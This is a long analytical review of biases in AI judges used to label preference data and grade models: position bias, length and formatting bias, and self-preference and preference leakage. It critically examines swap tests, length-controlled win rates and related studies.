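On JudgeBench, most judges became more sensitive to order, but Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro became less so, probably because they can usually identify the correct answers. Qwen 3 8B often can't, so pairs that are clear to those two models can be close calls for it.

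Comparing rates across studies is risky. Llama 3.3 70B changed its verdict on about 20 percent of MT-Bench pairs in Shi's study and 7.7 percent in Norman's, but the two teams used different pairs of answers and different prompts. The drop from GPT-4's 35 percent in 2023 to Gemini's 3.5 percent is also partly due to a change of test, since Norman and colleagues did not repeat Zheng's experiment with near-identical answers. Comparisons within Norman's table are safer, and they show clear improvement on JudgeBench but uneven improvement on MT-Bench, where GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-4.1.

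Norman's separate score for the size of the lean is less useful. It is the distance between 50 percent and the share of runs that the first answer wins. If every run had a winner, this distance could be at most half the rate of changed verdicts. For Qwen 3 8B it is 19.2 percentage points, slightly more than the full 18.9 percent rate of changed verdicts. Ties may explain this, because MT-Bench allows them. If a judge with no lean called a tie in 20 percent of runs, the first answer would win only 40 percent of runs, and the judge would score 10 points. The score also has no sign, so it doesn't show which position a judge favours.

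Other tests from 2025 and 2026 support the view that small judges still have a problem. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, which *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) 

takes as its title, is a fair question given its results. On 1,120 pairs of answers, swapping the order produced inconsistent verdicts 25.3 percent of the time with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4 percent with Qwen3-4B and 76.2 percent with the older Llama 3 8B.

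A judge can also lean almost entirely towards one position. In *BayesJudge* (2026), three judges compared summaries from the SummEval dataset in both orders. Where the order decided the verdict, Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured the second summary 794 times and the first only once. GPT-4o-mini favoured the second 273 times and the first 27 times. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was more balanced, favouring the second 68 times and the first 38 times. These counts show which way each judge leaned, but not how often the order decided the verdict.

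A judge's lean toward one position also distorts its measured agreement with people. The AI judges in *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) matched the human choice 63.0 percent of the time when the human-preferred answer came first and 69.3 percent when it came second. The judges therefore picked the second answer in about 53 percent of runs, a modest lean that still changed measured agreement by six points.

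Yagubyan's figure of 72 percent for "first-position bias" in GPT-4o-mini doesn't belong with these measurements. It is the share of questions (21 of 29) on which answer A won the majority of runs. But the study randomised which answer came first, and A seems always to have come from the same model. If so, a judge that chose only by position would have split its votes about evenly between A and B, and the 72 percent could just as well reflect a preference for one model's answers. The *BayesJudge* counts for GPT-4o-mini also point towards a bias for the second position, not the first.

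### Averaging the two orders

The standard remedy is to average both runs of the swap test, as Lee and colleagues did. Suppose a judge gives answer A a probability of 0.70 when A comes first and 0.40 when A comes second. The average is 0.55, so the soft label is [0.55, 0.45]. If the judge only picks a winner, A wins the first run and B wins the second. Zheng and colleagues call such a pair a tie, and count an answer as the winner only if it wins in both orders.

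Averaging the probabilities from the two orders removes the bias toward the response shown first. In the example, coming first adds 0.15 to A's probability and coming second subtracts 0.15, so the two shifts cancel. A developer who asked only once would have recorded 0.70 or 0.40, depending on the order.

But averaging the results from both orders can't produce a preference that the judge didn't have. A label of 0.55 gives very little information about which answer is better, and a reward model fits it best by scoring the two answers only 0.2 points apart. The developer also has to pay for two runs to get this label.

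The average can also understate a judge's confidence. *DIAL* (2026) instead estimates the lean separately from the quality of the answers, using the formula

log( p / (1 − p) ) = s_A − s_B + a·b

Here p is the probability that the judge prefers A, s_A and s_B are the judge's quality scores for the two answers, and b is the strength of its lean. The value of a is 1 when A comes first and −1 when A comes second. For the single pair above, the formula gives a corrected probability of 0.555, almost the same as the average. But if the two probabilities were 0.99 and 0.60, the average would be 0.80 and the corrected probability 0.92.

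*DIAL* estimates a judge's lean toward the first or second answer from many comparisons at once, so in principle a developer need not run every pair in both orders. The order still has to vary, because if a new model's answer always came second, nobody could separate its quality from the judge's lean. The formula also assumes that a judge has the same lean on every pair, which is doubtful across different tasks given what Shi and colleagues found.

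Calling inconsistent pairs ties can lower measured accuracy. *Judging the Judges* (2026), which is unrelated to Shi's paper of the same main title, found that swapping lowered accuracy by 4 to 13 percentage points on LLMBar, a benchmark where one answer is unambiguously better. Much of this loss may come from the scoring. When the order decides a pair, one of the two runs is right, so a single run in random order is right half the time, but a tie is always scored as wrong because the benchmark has no ties. If 20 percent of a judge's verdicts depended on order, calling them ties would lower its accuracy by 10 points even though its judgments were no worse. Soft labels would keep some of the information that a tie discards.

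Wang and colleagues compared swapping the order of the answers with repeating the same order, using six runs for each method. With GPT-4, six runs split between both orders matched the human majority 62.5 percent of the time, compared with 60.9 percent for six runs without the swap. With ChatGPT, the figures were 58.7 and 55.6 percent. Swapping did better with both models, but on 80 questions these gaps amount to only one to three pairs.

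A cheaper option is to ask about each pair once, in random order. Order still affects individual labels, but over a large dataset it favours neither answer on average, so it adds noise instead of teaching the reward model a consistent error. This may suit a developer who can use the savings to label more pairs, but it is a poor way to decide a single important comparison.

### Order effects in people

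Order can sway human raters too, but the evidence is limited. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a dataset of human preferences, annotators favoured the later response overall, with a 5.1 percent difference in preference. The paper suggests, as one possible explanation, that the later response may make a stronger impression. The difference was measured across the whole dataset, not with a swap test.

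The paper calls the human raters' order bias small next to the 25 to 75 percent that Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-4 and Claude. That comparison is unfair to the AI judges because their figures come from near-identical answers, chosen to make the test hard, while the human figure covers a whole dataset that also includes pairs with clear differences in quality.

*PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of answers in several languages, comes closer to a fair comparison. For both the human raters and an AI judge, it repeated 10 percent of the pairwise comparisons with the answers in swapped order. Both gave the same verdict more than 90 percent of the time on average, and neither showed a particular preference for one position.

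Order effects are harder to measure in people because their preferences are inconsistent. In the small retest described earlier, participants repeated their preference 68 percent of the time after three days. In a swap test, those participants would change their verdicts on about a third of pairs even if order had no effect. To detect an order effect, researchers would have to check whether the changes favour one position, or also retest people in the original order for comparison.

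None of these studies gave people and a 2026 frontier judge the same close pairs in both orders, so we can't tell from them which is less affected by order. The human half of such an experiment could follow *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023), where annotators judged 15 pairs of answers to each instruction and the same 15 pairs with the answers swapped.

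## Testing for a preference for length and style

A preference for length is harder to isolate than position bias, which is easy to test by swapping two answers without changing their text. Making an answer longer nearly always changes its content. A judge that prefers the longer answer may be rewarding the extra words, or an example or warning that the shorter one lacks. Tests on people have the same problem. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had attorneys compare pairs of legal documents again after inverting the lengths, and they acknowledge that this design can't separate a preference for length from a preference for the added content.

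### Separating padding from content

The crudest test is to make an answer longer without adding content. In *Rethinking LLM-based Preference Evaluation*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) repeated GPT-4's answers three times and had GPT-4 compare them with its normal answers. The tripled answers won less than half the time, so even the GPT-4 of late 2023 wasn't judging by length alone. But passing this test proves little, because padding in real answers is rarely so obvious.

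Soumik's *Judging the Judges* (2026) uses subtler padding and adds a control. For each of 50 questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a short answer, averaging 64 words, and an expanded version, averaging 178, with more elaboration but no new facts. The control is 25 further pairs, each matching a thorough answer of about 485 words with a copy cut to roughly 40 percent of its length. A judge that rewards length alone will choose the longer answer in both sets, while a judge that responds to content should prefer the complete answers to the truncated ones but has little reason to prefer the expanded answers.

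Padding only the worse answer can expose a judge that rewards padding but not one that punishes it, because that judge would have chosen the better answer anyway. Padding only the better answer has the opposite problem. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* therefore pads each answer in turn, whereas the benchmark it builds on padded only the worse one.

Where the better answer is known, developers don't need to write any padding. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) sorts existing pairs into two groups and subtracts one accuracy from the other:

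length bias = accuracy when the longer answer is better − accuracy when the shorter answer is better

If a judge is right on 90 percent of pairs where the better answer is longer and 70 percent of pairs where it is shorter, its length bias is +20 points. The extra content in longer answers doesn't directly justify this gap, because the judge should choose the better answer in both groups. The second group could still be harder for other reasons, for example if its longer answers contain errors that are hard to spot.

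*AudioJudge* (2025), a study of models that judge spoken answers, looks for a preference for longer answers only in pairs rated as ties. All the judges it tested favoured the longer answer in these pairs. This barely changed their rankings of the competing systems, partly because ties made up only about 20 percent of the data.

Formatting is easier to isolate than length. A developer can present the same content both as plain prose and in markdown, a notation for headings, bullet points and bold type, and see which version the judge prefers.

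### People prefer longer answers too

*AlpacaEval*'s evaluator table also shows how often each evaluator preferred the longer answer when the two differed by more than 30 characters. Crowdworkers preferred it 64% of the time and the benchmark's GPT-4 judge 68%, so they differed much less from each other than either did from an even split.

A rule that always picks the longer answer matches the human majority on 62.2 percent of pairs, only 3.5 points below a single crowdworker's 65.7 percent. Longer answers may have been better in many of these pairs, so the rule's success doesn't prove that the crowdworkers were biased. But *AlpacaEval* warns that crowdworkers often favour style over factual accuracy, and suggests that they may be the source of the length bias.

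If people are biased toward longer answers, a judge that shares the bias will score higher on agreement with them. Suppose two answers are equally good and 64 percent of people choose the longer one. A judge that always chooses the longer answer will agree with a randomly chosen person 64 percent of the time, while a judge that has no length preference and picks at random will agree only 50 percent of the time.

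Another judge in the table, based on Llama 3 70B, preferred the longer answer with a probability of 0.79, well above the human figure, yet it matched the human majority on 67.5 percent of pairs, more often than a crowdworker did. ChatGPT had a weaker length preference than people, at 0.59, but it matched the majority on only 57.3 percent of pairs, less often than the rule that ignores content. A developer comparing the two only on agreement would choose Llama and might not notice its strong preference for length. *AlpacaEval* recommends judges with a length preference below about 0.7 for this reason.

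Hu and colleagues argue that the length preference of trained models starts with human labels. In 14 widely used preference datasets, the chosen answers were generally longer than the rejected ones. The team then had ten reward models score three versions of GPT-4's answers. The average score was 1.16 for concise answers, 3.23 for normal ones and 4.09 for detailed ones, and all ten models ranked the detailed version highest and the concise version lowest.

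These results would look much the same if detailed answers were simply more useful. Hu and colleagues accept that length is only a surface feature, and split an answer's quality into two parts. "Desirability" covers qualities that don't depend on length, such as correctness and consistency. "Information mass" is the amount of information in the answer, measured by conditional entropy, which is roughly how unpredictable the text is given the question. The split explains why tripled answers lose, since repetition adds no information and makes the answer less coherent. It is less helpful with ordinary padding, because new filler sentences are also somewhat unpredictable and would raise the entropy. GPT-4 judged these comparisons, so they are only indirect evidence of what people prefer.

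People may also stop favouring longer answers when the difference in length is too large. In *Cheems* (2025), a study of Chinese-language preference data, both human annotators and GPT-4o tended to favour the longer answer when the difference was moderate, but people tended to choose the shorter one when it became too large. The paper describes these preferences as not very pronounced, but they suggest that an AI judge could agree with people when the difference is moderate and still favour the longer answer when people no longer do.

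### Length and formatting bias in five judges

Soumik ran five judges on the controlled pairs between April and June 2025. Each bias score is the share of verdicts for the markdown or longer answer minus the share for the other answer, with ties counting for neither. A score of 0 means no preference, and +1 means the judge always chose the markdown or longer answer.

| Judge | Markdown over prose | Longer over shorter | Chose complete over truncated |
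|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | 88% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | 96% |

All five judges usually recognised the complete answer, so content did affect their judgements. Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro also clearly favoured longer answers when the extra text added no facts.

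The study's claim that Claude Sonnet 4 prefers concise answers is weaker. A score of −0.12 means Claude chose the shorter answer in only six more of the 50 pairs than it chose the longer one, which could easily be chance. The score also depends on the prompt. With a prompt to reason step by step first, Claude's score rose to +0.06, and GPT-4o's rose from −0.04 to +0.26. These two judges have no fixed length preference that a developer could correct for.

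The length test has another flaw. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the "expanded" answer was shorter than the original. Soumik kept these pairs and scored each verdict by which answer was actually longer, so in about a third of the test, a judge that chose the longer answer was choosing the original.

The style test was better designed. The 50 original pairs always showed the markdown version first, so Soumik added mirrored copies with the prose first and averaged the results to cancel out position bias. The preference for markdown varied by topic. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 chose markdown every time on maths questions, scoring +1.00, but scored only +0.25 and 0.00, respectively, on creative writing. GPT-4o mostly preferred prose for creative writing, scoring −0.45. Headings and lists may make technical answers easier to read, in which case part of the style score isn't bias.

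To check this, two people, one of them Soumik, chose between the versions in 30 of the pairs. They preferred the markdown version 57 percent of the time, while the judges' rates ranged from 53 percent (GPT-4o) to 97 percent (Gemini 2.5 Pro). Soumik concludes that the four judges well above the human rate are biased. But the two people agreed on only 53 percent of pairs, and their combined rate has a margin of error of about 13 points.

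These rates are also hard to compare. If 57 percent of readers preferred markdown on every pair, a judge that always predicted the majority would choose markdown 100 percent of the time. Gemini could therefore reach 97 percent by correctly identifying a slight human preference and reporting only which response is preferred, not how many readers prefer it. Those verdicts would still make poor training labels, because a reward model trained on them would learn that nearly everyone prefers markdown.

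Position bias was at most 0.04 for all five judges, which Soumik calls negligible. But this test used two identical copies of an answer, so a judge could notice they were the same and call a tie. It doesn't show that order has no effect when the answers differ. When Gemini 2.5 Pro compared 400 MT-Bench pairs, 12 verdicts were ties. The number of ties rose to 54 when Soumik ran each pair in both orders and counted conflicting verdicts as ties. The study is good evidence that formatting can strongly influence a judge, but its position and style scores come from tasks of very different difficulty.

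Style also includes tone. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* tested Jev, the specialised judge described earlier, and seven similar models. Rewriting the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone lowered the accuracy of a typical judge from 99 to 42 percent.

### Newer measurements

Studies from 2026 disagree about how much length still matters, largely because they measure different things. Norman and colleagues calculated the correlation between the difference in answer length and the verdict for 21 judges on MT-Bench. It was below 0.011 for every judge, and they conclude that verbosity bias has become small under standard pairwise prompts. The 21 included all five of Soumik's judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B clearly favoured expanded answers in Soumik's test, but their correlations in this study were 0.0025 and 0.0011.

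An ideal judge wouldn't necessarily produce a correlation of zero. If longer answers on MT-Bench are better on average, an accurate judge should choose them more often, which would make the correlation positive. A judge that unfairly penalised length could cancel out that positive correlation and score zero. The values are also surprisingly small, since with 2,391 pairs, chance alone would typically produce correlations of about 0.02 in either direction. The calculation should be checked before anyone relies on it. Norman and colleagues caution that they used a single prompt template, and they don't claim the bias has disappeared.

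Controlled tests suggest that the strongest judges now penalise obvious padding. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested 15 judges, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.1, on pairs of equally good answers and found that plain filler counted against an answer, but elaboration that looked substantial could count in its favour. The tripled answers that lost in 2024 fit this pattern. A developer who tests a judge only with repeated text or empty phrases may therefore wrongly conclude that it has no verbosity bias.

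In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, five recent language models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, rejected good answers because of padding. The models were told to ignore length and compared two correct answers to maths and science questions, one clearer than the other. The study counts a model as biased if changing the prompt alters at least 5 more verdicts in 100 than sending the same prompt twice does. All five models met this threshold when padding was added to the clearer answer. But padding makes an answer less clear, and clarity was the main difference between the two answers, so some of the changed verdicts may be correct.

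Outside such controlled tests, longer answers still tend to score higher. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared how AI judges rated different answers to the same medical question, adjusting for which model wrote each answer and where it appeared. Answers twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on one set of questions and as much as 3 places higher on a set of longer conversations. These adjustments didn't account for content, so a longer answer might have ranked higher because it mentioned a side effect that the shorter one missed.

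One way to control for content is to subtract the score people gave an answer from the score the AI judge gave it. *DeepRepoQA* (2026) did this for questions about computer code and found a correlation of only 0.179 between an answer's length and the gap between AI and human scores, so length accounted for about 3 percent of the variation in that gap. On average, the AI judges gave lower scores than people to short, medium and long answers. But the subtraction also removes any reward for length that people and AI judges share, whether or not the extra length made the answer better.

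### Length-controlled win rates

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) instead corrects the benchmark's results for length after the judge has compared the answers. On AlpacaEval, a model answers 805 instructions, and a GPT-4 Turbo judge compares each answer with one from a baseline model. The model's win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers its answer. The correction estimates what this win rate would have been if both models' answers had been equally long.

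The first step is to fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(model wins) = sigmoid( (θ_m − θ_b) + φ · tanh( (L_m − L_b) / s ) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x )

Here m is the model under evaluation and b is the baseline. The first term, θ_m − θ_b, is the difference in general quality between them. In the second term, L_m and L_b are the lengths of the two answers, s is the standard deviation of the length difference, and φ is how strongly length affects the model's chances of being preferred. The tanh function flattens for large values, so going from 100 to 200 extra words matters more than going from 1,100 to 1,200. The last term accounts for the difficulty γ_x of each instruction and how much that difficulty affects each model.

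The second step is to set the length term to zero, keep everything else, and average the resulting probabilities over all 805 instructions. Suppose the quality term is −0.4, φ is 0.8, the instruction term is zero, and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is then 0.8 × tanh(1), or 0.61, and the predicted chance of winning is sigmoid(0.21), or 55 percent. Without the length term, the chance is sigmoid(−0.4), or 40 percent, so the model looked slightly better than the baseline only because its answer was longer.

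Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by telling models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. Before the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own normal answers ranged from 22.9 percent when concise to 64.3 percent when detailed. The correction narrowed that range to between 41.9 and 51.6 percent. It also moved an older version of GPT-4 with fairly short answers up 20 places on the leaderboard, while several open models with long answers fell by eight.

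A developer could exploit the correction by cutting short a model's poor answers and leaving its strong ones at full length. The regression would then attribute the losses to length and predict a high win rate at equal length. Doing this to GPT-4's answers gave a corrected win rate of 25.9 percent, compared with 3.7 percent before correction. The team therefore added a penalty that keeps φ small, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model's quality first. This reduced the manipulated win rate to 12.2 percent, still more than three times the uncorrected figure.

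The main evidence for the correction is that it brings the rankings closer to those of Chatbot Arena, where users put questions to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. According to *AlpacaEval*, the correlation between the two rankings rose from 0.93 to 0.98, where 1 would mean the same order. Dubois and colleagues give the starting figure as 0.94. They compared only 38 models, and their p-value for the improvement was 0.07, so chance could explain the improvement.

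A more basic objection is that the correction also removes credit for useful length. The regression includes an answer's length but not the reason for it. If a model writes more because it adds an example that the question calls for, and wins because of the example, φ can capture part of the example's effect, which the correction then removes. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which also tries to remove length bias, acknowledges that people often prefer detailed answers and sometimes explicitly ask for them. Dubois and colleagues list as a limitation their assumption that users want to compare models as if their answers were equally long.

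This objection also applies to comparing answers of similar length from the start. Hu and colleagues propose a version of AlpacaEval that picks a baseline answer in the same length range as the model's answer. This removes the need to estimate how the judge would choose between equally long answers, but a model still gets no credit for recognising when a question needs a longer answer.

Chatbot Arena votes can't show how much length should count, because the voters may be biased too. Dubois and colleagues call Arena only a "silver standard" and note that internet users may focus on surface features over factual accuracy. The higher correlation suggests that the uncorrected GPT-4 judge rewarded length more than Arena voters did, but it doesn't show that the voters rewarded it by the right amount. If they also gave too much credit to long answers, a ranking with no length bias would disagree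 with theirs.

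## Testing whether AI judges favour their own and related models

Self-preference is an AI judge's undue preference for its own answers or those of related models. A judge that rewards headings and bullet points also rewards the models that use them, which may include itself. Self-preference is hard to measure because a strong model is often right to prefer its own answer to a weaker model's.

### Separating deserved from undue preference

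The way around this is to compare the judge's verdicts with an independent reference standard on the same pairs. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, use a measure called error bias:

error bias = share of the rival's better answers that the judge rejects − share of its own better answers that it rejects

Suppose a judge compares its own answers with a rival's on 100 questions, and exactly one of the two answers is correct each time:

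| | Judge picks its own | Judge picks the rival's | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own answer correct | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Rival's answer correct | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Total | 66 | 34 | 100 |

The judge rejects 30 percent of the rival's correct answers (12 of 40) but only 10 percent of its own (6 of 60), an error bias of 20 points. It chooses itself 66 times when it should do so 60 times, but this difference understates the bias because random errors pull the total towards 50. A judge that made the same number of errors overall, at an equal rate in both groups, would have chosen itself only about 56 times.

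If the reference standard is a human majority that gives too much credit to long answers, even a fair judge that writes short answers will seem to favour itself. Error bias also doesn't show why a judge favours its own answers.

### Early evidence

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues raised the possibility that AI judges favour their own answers, which they called self-enhancement bias. Some of their judges gave their own answers a higher win rate than people did, but the team had too little data to conclude that the judges favoured themselves. Later accounts are often less careful. The online post *Manipulating Self Preference in LLMs* reports that GPT-4 consistently rates its own outputs above those of rival models, but a fair judge would do the same if GPT-4's answers were the best.

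Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, used a stricter definition of self-preference, in which a model rates its own text higher than other texts that human annotators consider equally good. They also asked whether models favour their own text because they recognise it. All three models they tested could tell their own text from other sources more than half the time. When the researchers fine-tuned models to become better or worse at this, self-preference rose and fell roughly in proportion.

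Fine-tuning can change more than a model's ability to recognise its own text, so the team also fine-tuned models on other properties that might explain the result. They claim only to have found signs of a causal link.

### Why a judge might favour its own text

Later experiments suggest that a judge can favour familiar text without recognising its source. Li and colleagues trained small "student" models on answers written by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, then asked those three models to identify their own students' answers. The three models did no better than guessing, with accuracies between 30 and 53 percent, but they often favoured their own students when judging. A small classifier trained on the students' answers could tell which of three students had written an answer 82.4 percent of the time, so the answers did contain recognisable traces.

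In an experiment covered by Nautilus' *We Attribute Personalities to Chatbots, Even When We Know Better* (2026), chatbots were also poor at recognising their own writing. They distinguished human from AI text 67 percent of the time, and people did so 83 percent of the time. But the texts were short self-descriptions in German, and the chatbots included small, dated models such as Phi-3 and Orca-2, so a frontier judge might do better.

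A name can also bias a judge. *The Bias Lives in the Weights*, a blog post, describes a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4o and Gemini rated options linked to their own companies above equivalent alternatives. When the researchers told a model that a competitor had made it, it favoured the competitor instead. Developers can prevent this by removing names from the answers, but this doesn't change the answers' style.

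Familiarity is a simpler explanation for self-preference than a judge recognising its own writing. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model, and a model's own writing usually has low perplexity for that model. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) attributes self-preference to judges tending to give low-perplexity text higher grades. If that is right, a judge should also favour another model's text when it reads like the judge's own.

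Li and colleagues tested the role of familiarity by having another model rewrite the students' answers while keeping their meaning. For the GPT and Gemini students, the score for how much judges favoured their own students fell from 17.5 percent to 9.0 percent when the rewriting removed the style, to 9.8 percent when it removed the formatting, and to 11.2 percent when it changed the wording. For the Llama and Gemini students, changing the wording made almost no difference. These results support a role for style, but rewriting also makes any two answers more alike, which could lower the score whatever the cause of the bias.

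Shared errors could produce self-preference even if style had no effect. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum points out that a judge evaluating an answer in effect answers the question again and compares the results. A judge that gets 2 hours 45 minutes for the earlier train question will mark that wrong answer as correct, and its own answer probably contains the same mistake. The commenter adds that the same would happen if a person graded an answer they had given earlier.

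The Decoder reports on CAPA, a measure that estimates how similar two models' errors are after correcting for chance. In experiments, AI judges tended to favour models whose errors resembled their own, but the researchers had yet to extend the measure to free-text answers. A developer could test for shared errors more directly by showing the judge the same mistake in its own answer and in another model's. If the judge accepts the mistake equally often in both, authorship doesn't explain why it does so.

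### The Yang study of 20 judges

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to measure self-preference without human labels. They had 20 models answer 100 AlpacaEval prompts. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10, and the team treated two answers to the same prompt as equally good if their average scores differed by at most 0.25 points.

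Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones from other models, seeing each pair in both orders. The team counted how often each model chose its own answer both times. They then subtracted a baseline, which was how often the same model chose a pre-selected answer both times when two other models had written the pair. The baseline is necessary because a judge that is easily swayed by order will rarely choose the same answer twice, whoever wrote it.

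Seven of the 20 judges are enough to show the range. Self-preference is in percentage points, and the last column shows how often the judge chose the better answer when the scores were at least 2.5 points apart:

| Judge | Chose own answer | Baseline | Self-preference | Accuracy on clear pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +22.6 | 82% |
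| Qwen3-235B | 50.4% | 41.5% | +9.0 | 86% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 37.3% | 33.7% | +3.5 | 85% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.7% | 0.7% | −0.1 | 51% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.9% | 27.1% | −15.1 | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 | 84% |

Eight judges favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three had no clear preference. Llama 3.2 3B scored near zero only because it almost never chose the same answer in both presentation orders, so its score isn't evidence that it judges fairly.

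Yang and colleagues' data don't establish the claim in their introduction that stronger models often have a larger self-preference. Across the 20 models, the correlation between accuracy on clear pairs and self-preference works out at about 0.17, or 0.34 if the direction of the bias is ignored. With so few models, neither figure is distinguishable from zero. The average quality of a model's answers wasn't significantly correlated with its bias either. The study better supports the weaker conclusion that a developer can't assume a capable judge is fair to other models.

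Some of the accuracy figures are also suspicious. The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking chose the better answer on only 55 and 51 percent of clear pairs, little better than guessing. The prompt required a single-letter reply, which may not have suited them. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro provided the reference scores, so the study can't show whether they favour their own answers.

A more serious problem is that the baseline doesn't remove the effect of a judge's general preferences, although the team claims it does. Which answer gets counted in a baseline pair is arbitrary, so a preference for bullet points raises the count about as often as it lowers it. A judge that prefers bullet points in anyone's answers and uses them heavily itself will therefore choose its own answers more often than the baseline and appear to favour itself. A judge that prefers bullet points but rarely uses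 them will appear to favour others, which could explain some of the negative scores. A better baseline would be how often other judges choose the same answers over the same rivals.

The reference scores are imprecise too. The two scoring models differed by an average of 0.54 points on the same answer, more than twice the margin for calling two answers equal. When three experts grouped 1,000 answers by quality, they agreed with the method about whether two answers were equally good in 79.8 percent of pairs. That is respectable, since the team had picked close cases, but some of the preferred answers may actually have been better.

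The study also tried to reduce the bias by having judges pick a winner separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, with the majority deciding the overall winner. This lowered self-preference by an average of 31.5 percent in four strongly biased judges. LongCat's fell by 69.9 percent, so the other three judges' fell by less than 20 percent on average. Asking judges to explain their reasoning first sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

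### Preference leakage

A judge may also favour another model trained on its answers, which Li and colleagues call preference leakage. The students described above were copies of two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, each fine-tuned on one large model's answers to 30,000 prompts. The three large models then judged comparisons between their own students and the others'.

The leakage score measures how much a student's win rate rises when its own teacher is the judge, relative to its average win rate under the two teachers. For Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6 percent. If the students were evenly matched, each would win about 62 percent of comparisons when its own teacher judged and 38 percent when the other did.

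Not every pair of teachers showed leakage. When GPT-4o and Llama were the teachers, the scores were −0.1 percent for Mistral students and 1.7 percent for Qwen students. These scores don't prove that the two judges were fair, because the score depends on disagreement between them. If GPT-4o and Llama have similar preferences, they could both overrate both sets of students and still score zero.

The team used the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini to test how closely related the judge and the teacher must be:

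| Relationship between judge and the model that wrote the training answers | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer was itself trained on the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family, same series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo) | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 2.8% |

An intermediate model offers little protection if it learned from the judge, while an older series from the same company had only a slight effect. Mixing in other training data reduced the leakage, but the team found no safe threshold.

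The result most relevant to RLAIF comes from a variant in which the teacher wrote no answers and only labelled pairs. The team trained students directly on these labels using direct preference optimization, which needs no separate reward model, and leakage was 5.2 percent. This suggests that a judge's preferences reach a student much less through labels than through answers the student imitates. However, the comparison covers only one pair of teachers and one small student model.

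These scores don't involve human verdicts, so we can't use them to tell which judge is closer to what people want. In a separate test, Li and colleagues used human labels for pairs in which one answer came from a model related to GPT-4, such as Vicuna. GPT-4's error bias in favour of these models was 17.8 points, close to the 20 points in the invented example. Prompting GPT-4 to avoid the bias didn't reduce it (18.3 points), but calibrating its outputs on a separate set of examples lowered it to 7.3.

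Preference leakage becomes a bigger problem when one model family writes the training answers, labels the pairs and grades the finished model. The training answers and labels can move the model towards the family's style, which the grader then rewards. The developer would see the scores improve even if users liked the answers no better. GPT-4's high average agreement with people on MT-Bench doesn't rule this out.

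Grading is the easiest step to separate from the others. Bai et al. and Lee et al. had people compare the finished models, so a judge's preference for models it had helped train could not have inflated those results. Developers who want an automatic grade can at least choose a judge that neither wrote nor labelled the training data. But they often can't check this for a model they didn't train, because few companies disclose where their training data came from.

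### How far family preference extends

Evidence that judges favour other members of their family is weaker than evidence that they favour their own students. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), a study of judges that handle both images and text, found that every model tested favoured its own outputs. Among models based on Qwen, nine of the 12 scores for one model's bias towards another were also positive. If each score were equally likely to be positive or negative, at least nine of 12 would be positive about 7 percent of the time, so this result is only suggestive.

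*Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026) describes a November 2026 experiment in which language models trained to have different characters evaluated the same stories. A judge's character affected its scores, but judges only slightly favoured stories written by models that shared their character or model family. Judges were also no better at recognising the author's character when the author was from their own family.

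Garg's result fits better with the 2.8 percent leakage between different series than with the 23.6 percent for the same model. A shared family name may matter little unless one model was trained on the other's text or both were trained on similar data. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) treats response style and post-training data as possible causes of self-preference, and both can differ within a family and be similar across companies. Choosing a judge from another company is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't guarantee independence. It also doesn't remove the judge's own preferences, which influenced Garg's scores even for stories by unrelated models.

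### What human raters favour instead

Human raters don't belong to a model family and don't normally grade their own answers. This is an advantage when a developer compares models from competing companies, since a person has no reason to share one competitor's writing habits or mistakes.

People can also favour authors who resemble them. *Verdicts on Reddit's Popular AITA Forum Shaped by…* (Herd, 2026) describes an analysis of 126,000 comments on a forum where users ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Commenters who shared the poster's age or gender were more likely to side with them. These were moral judgements about people, so the result doesn't show that raters prefer AI answers that sound like their own writing.

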